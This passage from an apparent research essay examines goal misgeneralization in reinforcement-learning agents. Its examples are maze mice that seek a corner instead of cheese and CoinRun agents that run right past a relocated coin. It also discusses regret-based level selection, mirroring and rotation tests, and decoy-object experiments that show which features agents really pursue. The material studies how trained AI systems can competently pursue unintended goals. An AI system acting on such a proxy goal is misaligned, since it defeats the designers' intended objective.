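$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C.$$

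The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every level and loses more than $C$ in each distinguishing level. It loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the other training levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. In later use, it loses more than $C$ in a fraction $\beta$ of the levels.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of training mazes have relocated cheese, training stops within 0.02 of the best return, and all later mazes have relocated cheese with $C = 0.5$. A corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 in training, so it counts as a success, but it loses more than 0.5 in the later mazes.

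The theorem leaves out inductive bias and chance, so it shows only that training can produce an agent that seeks the corner. Inductive bias may explain why the corner and the dish had different thresholds.

If the problem is that training stops too early, longer training should help, because it reduces $\varepsilon$. It helped a little in Cheese on a Dish, where agents with an $\alpha$ of 0.001 gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were still rarer, even 1.5 billion steps weren't enough to match what most of the alternative methods below achieved in 200 million.

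### Choosing training levels by regret

Instead of waiting for an agent to come across rare levels, one can look for levels where it does badly and train it on those. The measure Abdel Sadek and colleagues use is regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps from the mouse, and $\gamma = 0.999$. The best possible return is $0.999^{19}$, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets 0, so its regret is 0.98. If the cheese is in the corner and the mouse takes the shortest path, its regret is 0. An adversary that searches for high regret will therefore choose mazes with the cheese away from the corner as long as the mouse ignores the cheese, even though the adversary's objective doesn't mention corners.

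The ideal version of this method looks for the policy whose highest possible regret is as low as possible, an aim known as minimax expected regret. Let $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the average regret over levels from $\Lambda$. The second theorem says that if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of this aim,

$$\max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda) \leq \min_{\pi'} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon,$$

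then its return in later use is within $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon.$$

This holds because the agent can see the whole level, so one policy can follow the best route in every maze and the lowest achievable regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any levels the adversary chooses, including those the agent meets in later use. The proportion $\alpha$ doesn't appear in the result because the adversary can choose rare levels with any frequency.

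The guarantee holds only if the adversary can reach every relevant level and the reward is correct there. It is weaker for an agent that sees only part of a level, as in CoinRun. Suppose even the best policy has a regret of 0.3 in the hardest levels because it can't see which way to go. A policy with a regret of 0.3 in some easier set of levels can then still meet the minimax aim, even if a regret of 0 was possible there. The permitted shortfall in later use therefore grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + g$, where $g$ is the difference between the two unavoidable regrets, here 0.3.

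Choosing levels by regret also works better than the simpler method of choosing levels where the agent gets a low return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the simpler method. In most of the training mixtures, the cheese was out of reach in around 80 per cent of the levels the adversary chose, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary mazes. Unsolvable mazes have zero regret because no agent could do better in them.

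The experiments used two practical approximations to the ideal adversary. PLR$^\perp$, a form of prioritised level replay, draws levels from the training mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest regret, up to 4,096 levels. The agent trains only on those levels. ACCEL does the same but also edits the levels in its collection. In the main experiments, it made 12 small changes to each level, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's start, but never moved the cheese.

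In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods led agents to seek the cheese when only 1 per cent of the underlying levels had relocated cheese, and some worked with even fewer. The adversaries selected relocated-cheese levels far more often than they occurred in the mixture. The best version of ACCEL worked in all three environments tested, including at the lowest positive $\alpha$, 0.00001.

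Each update used 256 levels and 32,768 steps, so 200 million steps amount to about 6,100 updates and 1.6 million sampled levels. Only about 16 of those levels would have had the cheese in a random place. Ordinary training would use each of these only briefly, but ACCEL can keep a level, make copies with different walls and starting positions, and train on them for as long as the mouse gets them wrong.

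However, the adversary has no distinguishing levels to amplify if relocated cheese never occurs in the underlying levels and edits can't move the cheese. When the researchers allowed ACCEL to put the cheese in random places, it worked even with $\alpha = 0$. But a designer who hasn't thought of moving the cheese may not include that edit. PLR$^\perp$ can't edit levels at all and was generally less robust.

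The other weakness is in estimating regret. The best results came from using a shortest-path algorithm to calculate the highest possible return in each maze, which can't be done in most environments. The more practical estimate compares the agent's current return with its best previous return in that level. If a mouse has never reached the cheese in some maze, its best return is 0, so the estimated regret is also 0, even though this is where the mouse has most to learn.

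This may have caused the clearest failure, in Keys and Chests, where the mouse needs keys to open chests and gets a reward for each chest. Training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, a mouse that wastes time on surplus keys is unlikely to get a high return by chance, so the practical estimate missed the distinguishing levels. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training, but it did well with the exact calculation.

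### A map of cheese positions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also looked at how agents' success depends on where the cheese is. They made 122 versions of one maze, each with the same layout and mouse start but the cheese in a different place. They ran a trained agent for 512 steps in each version and coloured every cell of the maze by the agent's average return when the cheese was there.

Such a map can distinguish agents with the same average success rate. Suppose two mice each reach the cheese in half of the 122 versions. The first reaches it whenever it lies on or within a few cells of the mouse's route to the corner. The second reaches it almost everywhere in one half of the maze and almost nowhere in the other. The first pattern could come from a corner-seeker that sometimes runs into the cheese, or from a mouse that notices cheese only at close range. The second pattern is hard to explain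 by chance encounters and suggests a mouse that seeks cheese but fails to reach it in part of the maze.

In the maps from the experiment, the area where agents succeeded grew as $\alpha$ increased and as the training method became more advanced, though not always evenly. Some agents had blind spots, isolated cheese positions where they failed although they succeeded at many others. Even an agent with a good average score can therefore have an object goal that doesn't hold for every position.

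ACCEL's way of copying levels might produce such gaps. With only a handful of original relocated-cheese levels and edits that never move the cheese, an agent would train on many mazes but few cheese positions. Testing this would require comparing the blind spots with the cheese positions that occurred in training.

The published maps show only one maze layout, one start, and the first of eight training runs for each method and mixture. A blind spot might come from the cheese's position or from a junction on the way there that the mouse handles badly. Moving the mouse's start while leaving the cheese in the blind spot would help to distinguish the two. If the mouse reaches the cheese from the new start, the problem was probably on the old route.

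## Moving the walls and the start, and mirroring or rotating the level

An agent that runs past a relocated coin to the end of the level may have a direction goal (go right) or a landmark goal (reach the end wall), because going right leads to the wall. To tell which goal it has, an experimenter needs a level where going right leads somewhere else.

### A wall the agent can walk through

Langosco and colleagues built such a level by making CoinRun's end wall permeable. If the agent's goal was to be at the wall, it should have stopped there or come back after walking through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and always continued to the right, through the wall. If these cases were independent, one can be 95 per cent confident that the agent would stop at the wall less than 2.6 per cent of the time.

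The agent's moves after it touches the wall are still evidence about whether it seeks walls, even if touching the wall would achieve that goal. The network has no memory, so its output can't depend on whether the agent has already been at the wall. When the agent is just beyond the wall, the network receives a picture with the wall close behind the agent, as if the episode had started there. A network that sends agents to walls should then have turned this one round.

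This reply assumes that the network can recognise the wall from the far side. *Understanding RL Vision* identified a long wall facing left as one of the patterns a CoinRun network detected, but an agent beyond the wall would see it facing right. The agent had also never practised stopping at the wall, because in training it reached the coin first, which ended the episode. The test is therefore strong evidence against a goal of reaching the wall and staying there, but it doesn't show that the actor ignores walls. An agent that was more likely to press right when it saw a wall ahead would have behaved the same way.

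### What the critic valued

In a typical episode with a permeable wall, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually lies in training. The actor then moved the agent away from this highest-valued state.

Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's average estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They then calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate, and the end wall showed at least as much influence as the coin. They allow that the coin may still have had some influence. They didn't rely on whether a feature appeared to raise or lower the estimate, because buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise it.

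We therefore can't assign the agent a single goal here. The actor and the critic share a convolutional network, but the actor's behaviour fits "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "move to the wall". Only the actor matters for predicting where the agent will go. A prediction based on the critic alone would have been that the agent would stop at the wall, which was wrong all 114 times.

The critic matters again if training continues. PPO judges an action partly by how the critic's estimate $V$ changes from one state $s$ to the next state $s'$:

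$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the estimate is 9 beside the wall and 5 beyond it. Walking through the wall then gives $\delta = 0 + 0.999 \times 5 - 9 \approx -4$, so further training would at first discourage the agent from walking through. The actor might begin staying at the wall until the critic's estimate there fell for lack of reward. An experimenter testing what an agent learned in its original training should therefore not let it learn during the test.

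A better critic might not solve the problem either. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values.

### Two versions of CoinRun

Earlier attempts to identify what a CoinRun agent responds to gave less clear results, partly because they mixed two versions of the game. For their 2021 paper, Koch and colleagues reused the agent from *Understanding RL Vision*. The coin seemed to raise the critic's value estimate in ordinary levels, but this effect mostly disappeared when the coin was relocated. None of the patterns they extracted from the network seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings.

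Jacob Hilton, first author of *Understanding RL Vision*, pointed out that this agent had trained on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the later Procgen version. The two versions look different. For instance, only the original has grey squares in the top left of the picture. The agent therefore faced two changes at once, either of which could have weakened its response to coins.

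Hilton also noticed that Koch and colleagues had used the relocated-coin levels both to select the most important patterns and to measure how much those patterns affected the critic. The network could still have contained a coin detector that this selection left out because it had less effect in those levels.

The mix-up affects these comparisons and the observation that the agent from *Understanding RL Vision* runs past relocated coins. In that test the agent still ran competently to the end of the level, so the change of version can't have harmed its other skills much, but it may have made coins harder to recognise. Relocating the coins in the original version would show whether it did. The permeable-wall test and the comparison of 950 images aren't affected, because Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on levels adapted from Procgen.

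### Moving the start

An experimenter can also keep the walls and the reward in place and start the agent somewhere new. This mainly tests for route responses, which will usually break down or lead to the wrong place from a new start.

Experiments with racing drones show both kinds of failure, although they changed the track rather than the start. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, compared agents trained on a single racetrack with an agent trained on a changing set of tracks. On unseen tracks, the single-track agents succeeded 0 per cent of the time, while the other agent succeeded 69.8 per cent of the time. One single-track agent wrongly turned right on a new track, apparently because its training track began with a right turn.

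In another test, the researchers added a gate on the path that a single-track drone was already flying. The drone crashed, whereas it would have flown through the new gate if it had been replaying a list of moves. Its actions evidently depended on its observations, which included the relative positions of the next two gates, but they didn't work when those observations differed from the ones on its usual route.

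If an agent copes with new starts, it probably hasn't learned a simple route response. Whether it has learned a direction or a place is often still unclear. Suppose the target is at square $x^*$ of a straight level and the agent starts at square $s$. An agent that seeks this place goes right if $s < x^*$ and left if $s > x^*$, while an agent with a direction goal goes right from every start. Only starts beyond the target separate the two. If the level has $L$ squares and the experimenter chooses the start at random, the probability of such a start is

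$$\frac{L - x^*}{L}.$$

With the target at square 60 of 61, only one square (1.6 per cent) lies beyond it. Adding 20 squares beyond the end raises this to 21 of 81 (26 per cent). The experimenter can also choose a start beyond the target every time. Starts on the near side would not help separate the goals, however many were used.

Random starts are more informative in a maze, because an agent that only favours up and right will get stuck in dead ends from some starting positions. But if the corner is always the same cell, random starts don't distinguish an agent that seeks the corner from one that seeks that cell.

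For CoinRun, a good test would extend the level to the right, remove the coin and start the agent just beyond the end wall, with the wall still in view. An agent with a direction goal should run right, and one with a landmark goal should turn back toward the wall. If the coin stayed in front of the wall, a coin-seeking agent would also turn back.

An agent may also fail to turn back because it has never learned to run left, as with Armstrong and colleagues' agent, which jumped against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it. One can check this by putting an agent trained on randomly placed coins in the same level, this time with the coin present. If that agent doesn't turn back either, the level may be too unfamiliar. If it does, the level is manageable, but the agent under test may still lack the other agent's practice.

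### Agents that get stuck

Some test results don't reveal the agent's goal. For example, the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved in DistShift, a test from the MiniGrid collection of simple grid environments. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) first reported this result, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents the same case.

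From the path alone, one could hardly tell whether an agent stuck in front of relocated lava was heading for the corner, going right or looking for the goal square, because in each case it might have lacked the skill to get past. Getting stuck is about equally likely under all three explanations, so it is very little evidence for any of them. Policies that nobody could read, such as neural networks, also got stuck.

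The policy can be read here because it is a decision tree that checks individual cells in the agent's 3 by 3 view. The tree mostly keeps an empty cell on the agent's left, which makes the agent follow the wall, and stops the agent from stepping into lava. It has no rule for going round lava. In Orseau and colleagues' terms, this looks more like a device reacting to its immediate surroundings than an agent pursuing a goal. With such a small view, the agent also couldn't have seen the goal square from most of the level.

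After retraining with the goal and lava in random positions, the agent could recognise the goal square and walk into it. This shows that the method could produce a suitable policy, but not what goal, if any, the first agent had.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their trained agents on 256 distinguishing levels with a second reward function, never used in training, that rewarded pursuing the proxy. Agents that did badly on the true goal did well on the proxy, so they were still competent. The DistShift case lacks this check. A DistShift agent that got stuck halfway would have scored badly on both "reach the goal square" and "reach the corner". However, an agent that scores badly on both could still be competently pursuing a third goal that nobody has thought of.

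Armstrong and colleagues describe a harder case in CoinRun. Their standard agent stayed at the left of a level and didn't approach a coin that had monsters near it, while their ACE agent jumped straight to the coin. They suggest that the standard agent was trying to get round the monsters and go right. That seems plausible, but the agent didn't get far enough in this level to confirm it. An agent that sought the coin but was bad at dodging monsters might also have stayed at the left.

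### Mirroring the layout, the picture or the controls

Mirroring a level also separates "go right" from "go to the end". No published experiment seems to have done this with CoinRun agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end, so the predictions here follow from the definitions of the goals.

In the mirrored layout, the agent starts at the far right, and the coin lies at the far left, in front of the end wall. An agent with a direction goal presses right, runs into the edge of the level next to its start and stays there. An agent that seeks either the end wall or the coin runs left and gets the coin. This level therefore separates the direction goal from the other two, but not those two from each other.

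Moving the coin as well, to a platform halfway along the level and away from the usual path, separates all three goals. The agent with the direction goal still stays near the start, the one with the coin goal stops at the coin, and the one with the landmark goal goes on to the left-hand wall.

However, the agent sees only part of the level. A coin-seeker may have learned to go right until it sees a coin, because that always worked in training. In a long mirrored level, it would go right and never see the coin, just like an agent with a direction goal. A level short enough to show the coin and the end wall from the start reduces this problem. Flat ground also helps, because the agent then doesn't have to jump over chasms to its left.

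"Mirroring" can also mean flipping the picture after the game has drawn it, or swapping the left and right controls. These changes have different effects. The table compares an agent that always presses right with one that presses towards a coin in view, in a short, flat level:

| Change | Always presses right | Presses towards the coin |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Mirrored layout | Stays near the start | Gets the coin |
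| Flipped picture | Gets the coin | Stays near the start |
| Swapped controls | Stays near the start | Stays near the start |
| Flipped picture and swapped controls | Stays near the start | Gets the coin |

An experimenter who flipped only the picture and looked only at the rewards would misidentify which agent has the wrong goal. The coin is to the agent's right in the level but to its left in the picture, so the coin-seeker presses left and moves away from it. The other agent presses right as usual and gets the coin.

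Swapping only the controls does not distinguish the two agents. Both see an ordinary picture, press right and run left. Without memory or further training, neither can find out that the controls have changed.

Flipping the image and swapping the left and right controls both at once gives the network the same task as mirroring the layout, apart from details of how the game draws things. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) uses this equivalence to produce extra training data for indoor robots. It flips the images from before and after a movement, swaps "turn left" and "turn right", and leaves "move forward" unchanged. It also reverses the sign of the robot's sideways movement and rotation to match.

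The choice of mirror axis also matters, because a mirror can test for a direction goal only if it reverses that direction. Exchanging left and right does this in CoinRun. *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (2023), which reflects recorded movements of simulated bodies to get more training data, includes both kinds of mirror. Exchanging a two-legged walker's left and right legs doesn't change its reward. Exchanging a four-legged body's front and back legs changes its forward velocity from $v$ to $-v$, so the part of the reward for moving forward changes sign.

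### How mirroring can destroy competence

Real agents may handle a mirrored level much worse than the idealised agents in the table. In *MirrorDuo*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to imitate 200 demonstrations, all from one side of the workspace, and then tested them with the objects on the other side. One network's success rate fell from 92 per cent in the original arrangement to 0 in the mirrored one on a task called Square, and from 69 per cent to 0 on another called Coffee.

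This happened even though the researchers had built mirror symmetry into the network. The network produces movements by repeatedly removing noise from a random starting point, and each of these steps respects the symmetry. But it also adds fresh random noise at every step, and Zhuang and colleagues think this broke the symmetry overall.

A success rate of 0 doesn't show whether the arm reached for the old location or moved incoherently. Results with mirrored training data suggest that a lack of suitable training was a large part of the problem. When the researchers flipped about half of the training images and transformed the arm's recorded positions and movements to match, the same network succeeded in 54 per cent of mirrored attempts on Square and 26 per cent on Coffee. Another type of network, with pretrained vision and random images laid over its training pictures, succeeded in 93 per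 cent of attempts on mirrored Square, compared with 95 per cent on the original. On Coffee, its success rate was 33 per cent on the mirrored version and 62 per cent on the original.

Flipped pictures also show things that never occur in reality, such as the robot's wrist sticking out to the left instead of the right. When Zhuang and colleagues moved the camera back so that the elbow and shoulder were also visible, transfer to the mirrored side became considerably harder.

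A failure is easier to interpret when researchers report where it happened. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Local Path Following* (2024) tested simulated racing cars on a reversed version of their training track. Two agents, trained with different methods, had both completed a median of 100 per cent of the original track. On the reversed track, the first agent's median was 72 per cent, but no attempt ended near that point. Five attempts completed the track, and the others ended 43 to 45 per cent of the way round, at a left turn tighter than any on the original track. The second agent never got past 55 per cent. It failed where two parts of the track come close together and cones from the wrong part come into view. These capability failures at particular places don't suggest that either agent preferred one direction round the track.

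Changing only the picture is particularly risky. For example, Shah and colleagues' agent stopped doing anything coherent when its picture was upside down. In slides about their CoinRun experiments, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with a change in contrast, which moves nothing in the picture.

Swapped controls cause a different problem, because the agent's corrections now make its errors worse. *What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa* (2022) studies this with a very simple task. The agent chooses a number $a$, the outcome is $y = wa + c$, and the reward is

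$$r = -(y^* - y)^2,$$

where $y^*$ is the target. The reversal changes the sign of $w$. Because $c = y^*$ in this task, the best action is $a = 0$ both before and after the reversal, but every other action now misses on the opposite side.

Suppose $w$ was 1 and is now −1, and the agent chooses $a = 0.1$. The outcome is 0.1 below the target. Under the old rule, increasing $a$ would correct this, but now it pushes the outcome further below the target. Likewise, if a CoinRun agent's controls were swapped and it tried to back away from a saw, it would walk into the saw. We would learn from its death about its control of the character, but hardly anything about its goal.

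### Rotating a maze

Rotation makes little sense in CoinRun, because gravity would pull the character towards what used to be a side wall. Mazes seen from above don't have this problem. The predictions here are again derived rather than observed, because the published maze experiments with a fixed reward corner moved the cheese and not the whole maze.

If a maze has the mouse in the bottom-left corner and the cheese in the top-right one, rotating everything a quarter turn anticlockwise puts the mouse at the bottom right and the cheese at the top left. A cheese-seeking mouse then goes to the top left. A mouse that has learned to go to the top-right corner goes to the top right, and so does one with a location goal for that cell. Moving the cheese separates these goals in the same way, so rotation adds only a new start.

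Rotation would be more useful if the training mazes contained a landmark. If the walls near the rewarded corner were always blue, a mouse might learn to go to the blue walls. After the rotation, with the cheese removed, that mouse would go to the top left, while a mouse with a location goal would still go to the top right. Researchers would have to slide the maze within a larger grid, as in the rat experiments, to test whether the second mouse is seeking a fixed cell.

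Rotating the layout should do little harm to competence in plain mazes, since the generator could have produced the rotated maze. But if only the picture is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, pressing "up" moves the mouse left in the picture, so even a mouse that seeks the cheese and can see it will go the wrong way.

Studies of data augmentation, which alters training images to make agents more robust, suggest that rotation suits few games. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the most helpful alteration for each Procgen game. Rotation was best only for CaveFlyer, and flipping was best only for BossFight. Random changes to the image's colours and textures were best for CoinRun, and cropping was best for Maze. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that rotation is often destructive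 in games other than CaveFlyer.

*SiT* (2024) compares ordinary networks with one designed to cope with rotated and mirrored inputs. Agents learn to cross rivers of lava in a MiniGrid environment and are then tested with rotated observations and new start and goal positions. The specialised network could be a useful control, because rotation should impair its competence less. But its built-in symmetry may also make some direction goals harder to learn, so its behaviour wouldn't necessarily show which goal an ordinary network had learned from the same levels.

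## Decoy objects and the features that identify a target

An object goal may depend on the target's colour, its shape or both, or on something else that always lay next to it. To find out which, researchers use decoys, which are unrewarded objects that share some features or history with the target. Relocating the target doesn't show whether colour or shape matters, because both move with it.

### A yellow gem and a red line

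Langosco and colleagues ran a decoy test in an environment they call Maze II. They trained a mouse in computer-generated mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so no fixed place or direction predicted where it was. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. Apart from sometimes getting stuck in a corner, the mouse chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102). The training reward is consistent with wanting the mouse to collect lines or yellow things, so this is goal misgeneralization if the designers intended lines, but the mouse did well if they intended yellow things.

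With 102 independent trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 82 to 94 per cent, so chance can't explain the result. But Langosco and colleagues left out mazes where the mouse had to cross the red line to reach the gem, and they don't mention leaving out mazes where the gem blocked the way to the line. If they kept those mazes, this raised the gem's share regardless of which object the mouse preferred.

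The images given to the network were also flawed. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the network, which leaves only two or three pixels per side for each square of a large maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked 100 levels and found that the line had vanished in about half of them and the gem in about 20 per cent. The two yellows were also slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

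Because the lines sometimes vanish, a mouse with no preference could reach the gem more than half the time. For a rough estimate, suppose the two objects vanish independently and the mouse goes to whichever one it can see. It would see only the gem in 40 per cent of levels, only the line in 10 per cent, both in 40 per cent and neither in 10 per cent. If it picked at random in the last two cases, it would reach the gem 65 per cent of the time. If it always picked the gem when it saw both, it would reach the gem 85 per cent of the time. The observed 89 per cent therefore suggests a real preference for the gem, but the right baseline is closer to 65 per cent than to 50.

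### Colour channels and random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze without these flaws. It was always 5 by 5 squares, with objects in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking. It had no dead ends, so the mouse could always reach either object without crossing the other. They trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

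Most of these agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several competent ones had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. If colour had simply mattered more than shape to the agents' choices, they should have chosen the gem both times.

The explanation is probably that the network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow pixel is high in red and green and zero in blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the green channel alone. Against a black background, this agent can't tell a green line from the yellow one it trained on, and it can't detect a red line at all. When it picks the yellow gem over the red line, it may only be going to the one object it can detect, even though the choice looks like a preference for colour over shape.

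To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents in mazes with black backgrounds. These agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the channel explanation predicts. This relationship accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents, so other factors may also have influenced their choices. One agent strongly preferred green lines to red ones but still chose the red line over the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape.

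Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, so the line appeared only in the red channel. They expected no goal misgeneralization, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each. Perhaps the green in the yellow line put some of them off. In other tests, these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have mistaken these lines for walls. An agent that chooses one object over another may therefore be attracted to the first or just avoiding the second.

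### Twelve training objects and 276 pairs

A test with one pair of shapes can't show whether agents generally prefer shape or colour. Brown and Young used 12 training objects: a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue. Their mazes had 8 by 8 cells, each drawn with 16 by 16 pixels. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The episode ended after 200 steps.

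The researchers trained one agent on each of 12 objects, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, with one copy for each red or black object. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in the main analysis. For the tests, they added the color green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent had 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if either.

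To summarise these choices, they gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}.$$

"Neither" counts as a third competitor, with its score set to 0. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20. A beat both B and "neither" by three to one, so it gets a score of about 191. B tied with "neither", so it gets 0.

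The scores can be used to predict an agent's choices between pairs of objects it hasn't faced. If it chooses A over B with odds of 3 to 1 and B over C with the same odds, it should choose A over C with odds of 9 to 1. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the preferred object in the rest, and they were right in 89.73 per cent of cases. Nothing in training required the agents to be this consistent about objects they had never seen. The average covers a larger set of nearly 300 agents, including some trained with an unrewarded object in view, and leaves out near-ties.

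On average, agents followed the shape of their training object more than its colour. The cross had the strongest influence of any feature and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too. But preferences varied widely with the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and showed only a slight preference for diamonds.

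Preferences also persisted after the training that produced them. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. A decoy test can therefore reveal what an agent learned in earlier stages of training as well as in the most recent one.

### Predicting preferences from training

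Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, the latent variables, and simulates how training would change them. These numbers determine a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value $v$ is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. If the object is the only one in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability

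$$p = \frac{e^v}{1+e^v}.$$

Simulated training adjusts the latent variables to increase

$$J = p + \tau h(p),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when $p$ is one half. This second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming completely reliable. $J$ is highest when $v = 1/\tau$, so training moves the goal object's value towards that level and then stops. In the simplest version, the object's two features share the increase in proportion to their salience, meaning how readily training changes their values.

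Suppose values start at 0, training stops when the goal object reaches 3, and shapes are twice as salient as colours. These numbers are invented:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.67 | 2 | 1.33 |

In the last row, the red cross starts the second stage with a value of 1, because red is already worth 1. Training adds only 2 more, a third of it to red and two-thirds to the cross. As a result, the cross is worth less and red is worth more than if the agent had trained only on the red cross. The diamond keeps its value because the second stage never involves diamonds. Brown and Young observed all three effects in real agents. In this example, the agent would prefer a red diamond, worth 3.67, to the red cross it trained on last.

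The full method also allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another. A matrix $S$ describes these effects. If $\phi$ lists the features of the training object and $\phi'$ those of some other object, and all values start at 0, the other object's value after training is

$$v' = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi'^{\top} SS^{\top} \phi}{\phi^{\top} SS^{\top} \phi}.$$

With the fitted numbers, the agent should prefer shape after training on a red cross but colour after training on a red diamond. Training on the red cross gives a blue cross a value of 0.90 and a red plus 0.42, so if the agent reaches one of them, it should be the blue cross 62 per cent of the time. Training on the red diamond gives a blue diamond a value of 0.60 and a red plus 1.04, so if the agent reaches one of them, it should be the red plus 61 per cent of the time.

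The method uses the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When fitted to all the data, it correctly predicted for 88 per cent of pairs which object an agent would reach more often, again leaving out near-ties. This fell to 77 per cent for a version that ignored the first training stage, but only to 87 per cent for one that ignored the order of the stages. Order therefore seems to matter much less overall than which objects the agent trained on.

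### Why the results seem to conflict

The mouse in Maze II followed colour, while Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape. Image resolution probably explains part of the difference. In a large Maze II level, a visible object is only one to four coloured pixels, which is enough to show a colour but hardly a shape. But resolution can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also chose the yellow gem over the red line in the simplified maze, where the shapes were easy to see.

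The palette is my best guess for much of the rest.

Yellow uses both the red and green colour channels, so a red line keeps only half of the signal that marked the yellow line, while a yellow gem keeps all of it. In Brown and Young's palette, red, green and blue each use a single separate channel. Background texture also matters, since red and green lines gave different results against textured backgrounds but similar results against black.

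The choice of shapes may matter just as much. If an agent can follow shape after training on a red cross and colour after training on a red diamond, it could easily follow colour after training on a yellow diagonal line too. In that case there is no conflict, and Maze II is one of the combinations in which the agent follows colour.

Random seeds are less likely to explain the behaviour in Maze II, since Langosco and colleagues saw it with several seeds and most of the 100 simplified-maze agents behaved the same way. Seeds could more easily explain the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond, because Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. Their averages over many agents are less likely to depend on the seed.

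The networks also differed. Brown and Young used three convolutional layers followed by a dense layer, and Maze II used a residual convolutional network. Earlier studies found that convolutional networks tend to classify images by shape, but both networks are convolutional, so that tendency alone can't explain the disagreement. Training both networks on the yellow line, in both sets of mazes, would show how much the architecture matters.

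### A dish under the cheese

A decoy doesn't have to look like the target. In the Cheese on a Dish environment, the dish is linked to the cheese only because it usually lies under it. The network receives the two objects on separate grids instead of in a picture, so neither can resemble the other or vanish as the line did in Maze II. Touching either object ends the episode, but only the cheese gives a reward, so when they are apart the mouse can choose only one.

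If the mouse goes to the dish, it might want the dish itself, or it might accept either object and have gone to the nearer one. Showing it each object alone helps to tell these goals apart. The predictions in this table follow from the definitions of the goals and ignore accidental contact:

| Learned goal | Cheese alone | Dish alone | Both, in different places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Goes to it | Ignores it | Cheese |
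| Dish | Ignores it | Goes to it | Dish |
| Either object | Goes to it | Goes to it | Often the nearer one |
| Cheese on a dish | Ignores it | Ignores it | Neither |

The maze walls are random, so the dish sometimes blocks the only path to the cheese. A cheese-seeking mouse can't reach the cheese in these mazes, because stepping on the dish ends the episode. Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for this by treating a separate dish as an obstacle when they calculate the best possible return. An experimenter who wants to measure preferences should leave these mazes out.

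### Surplus keys

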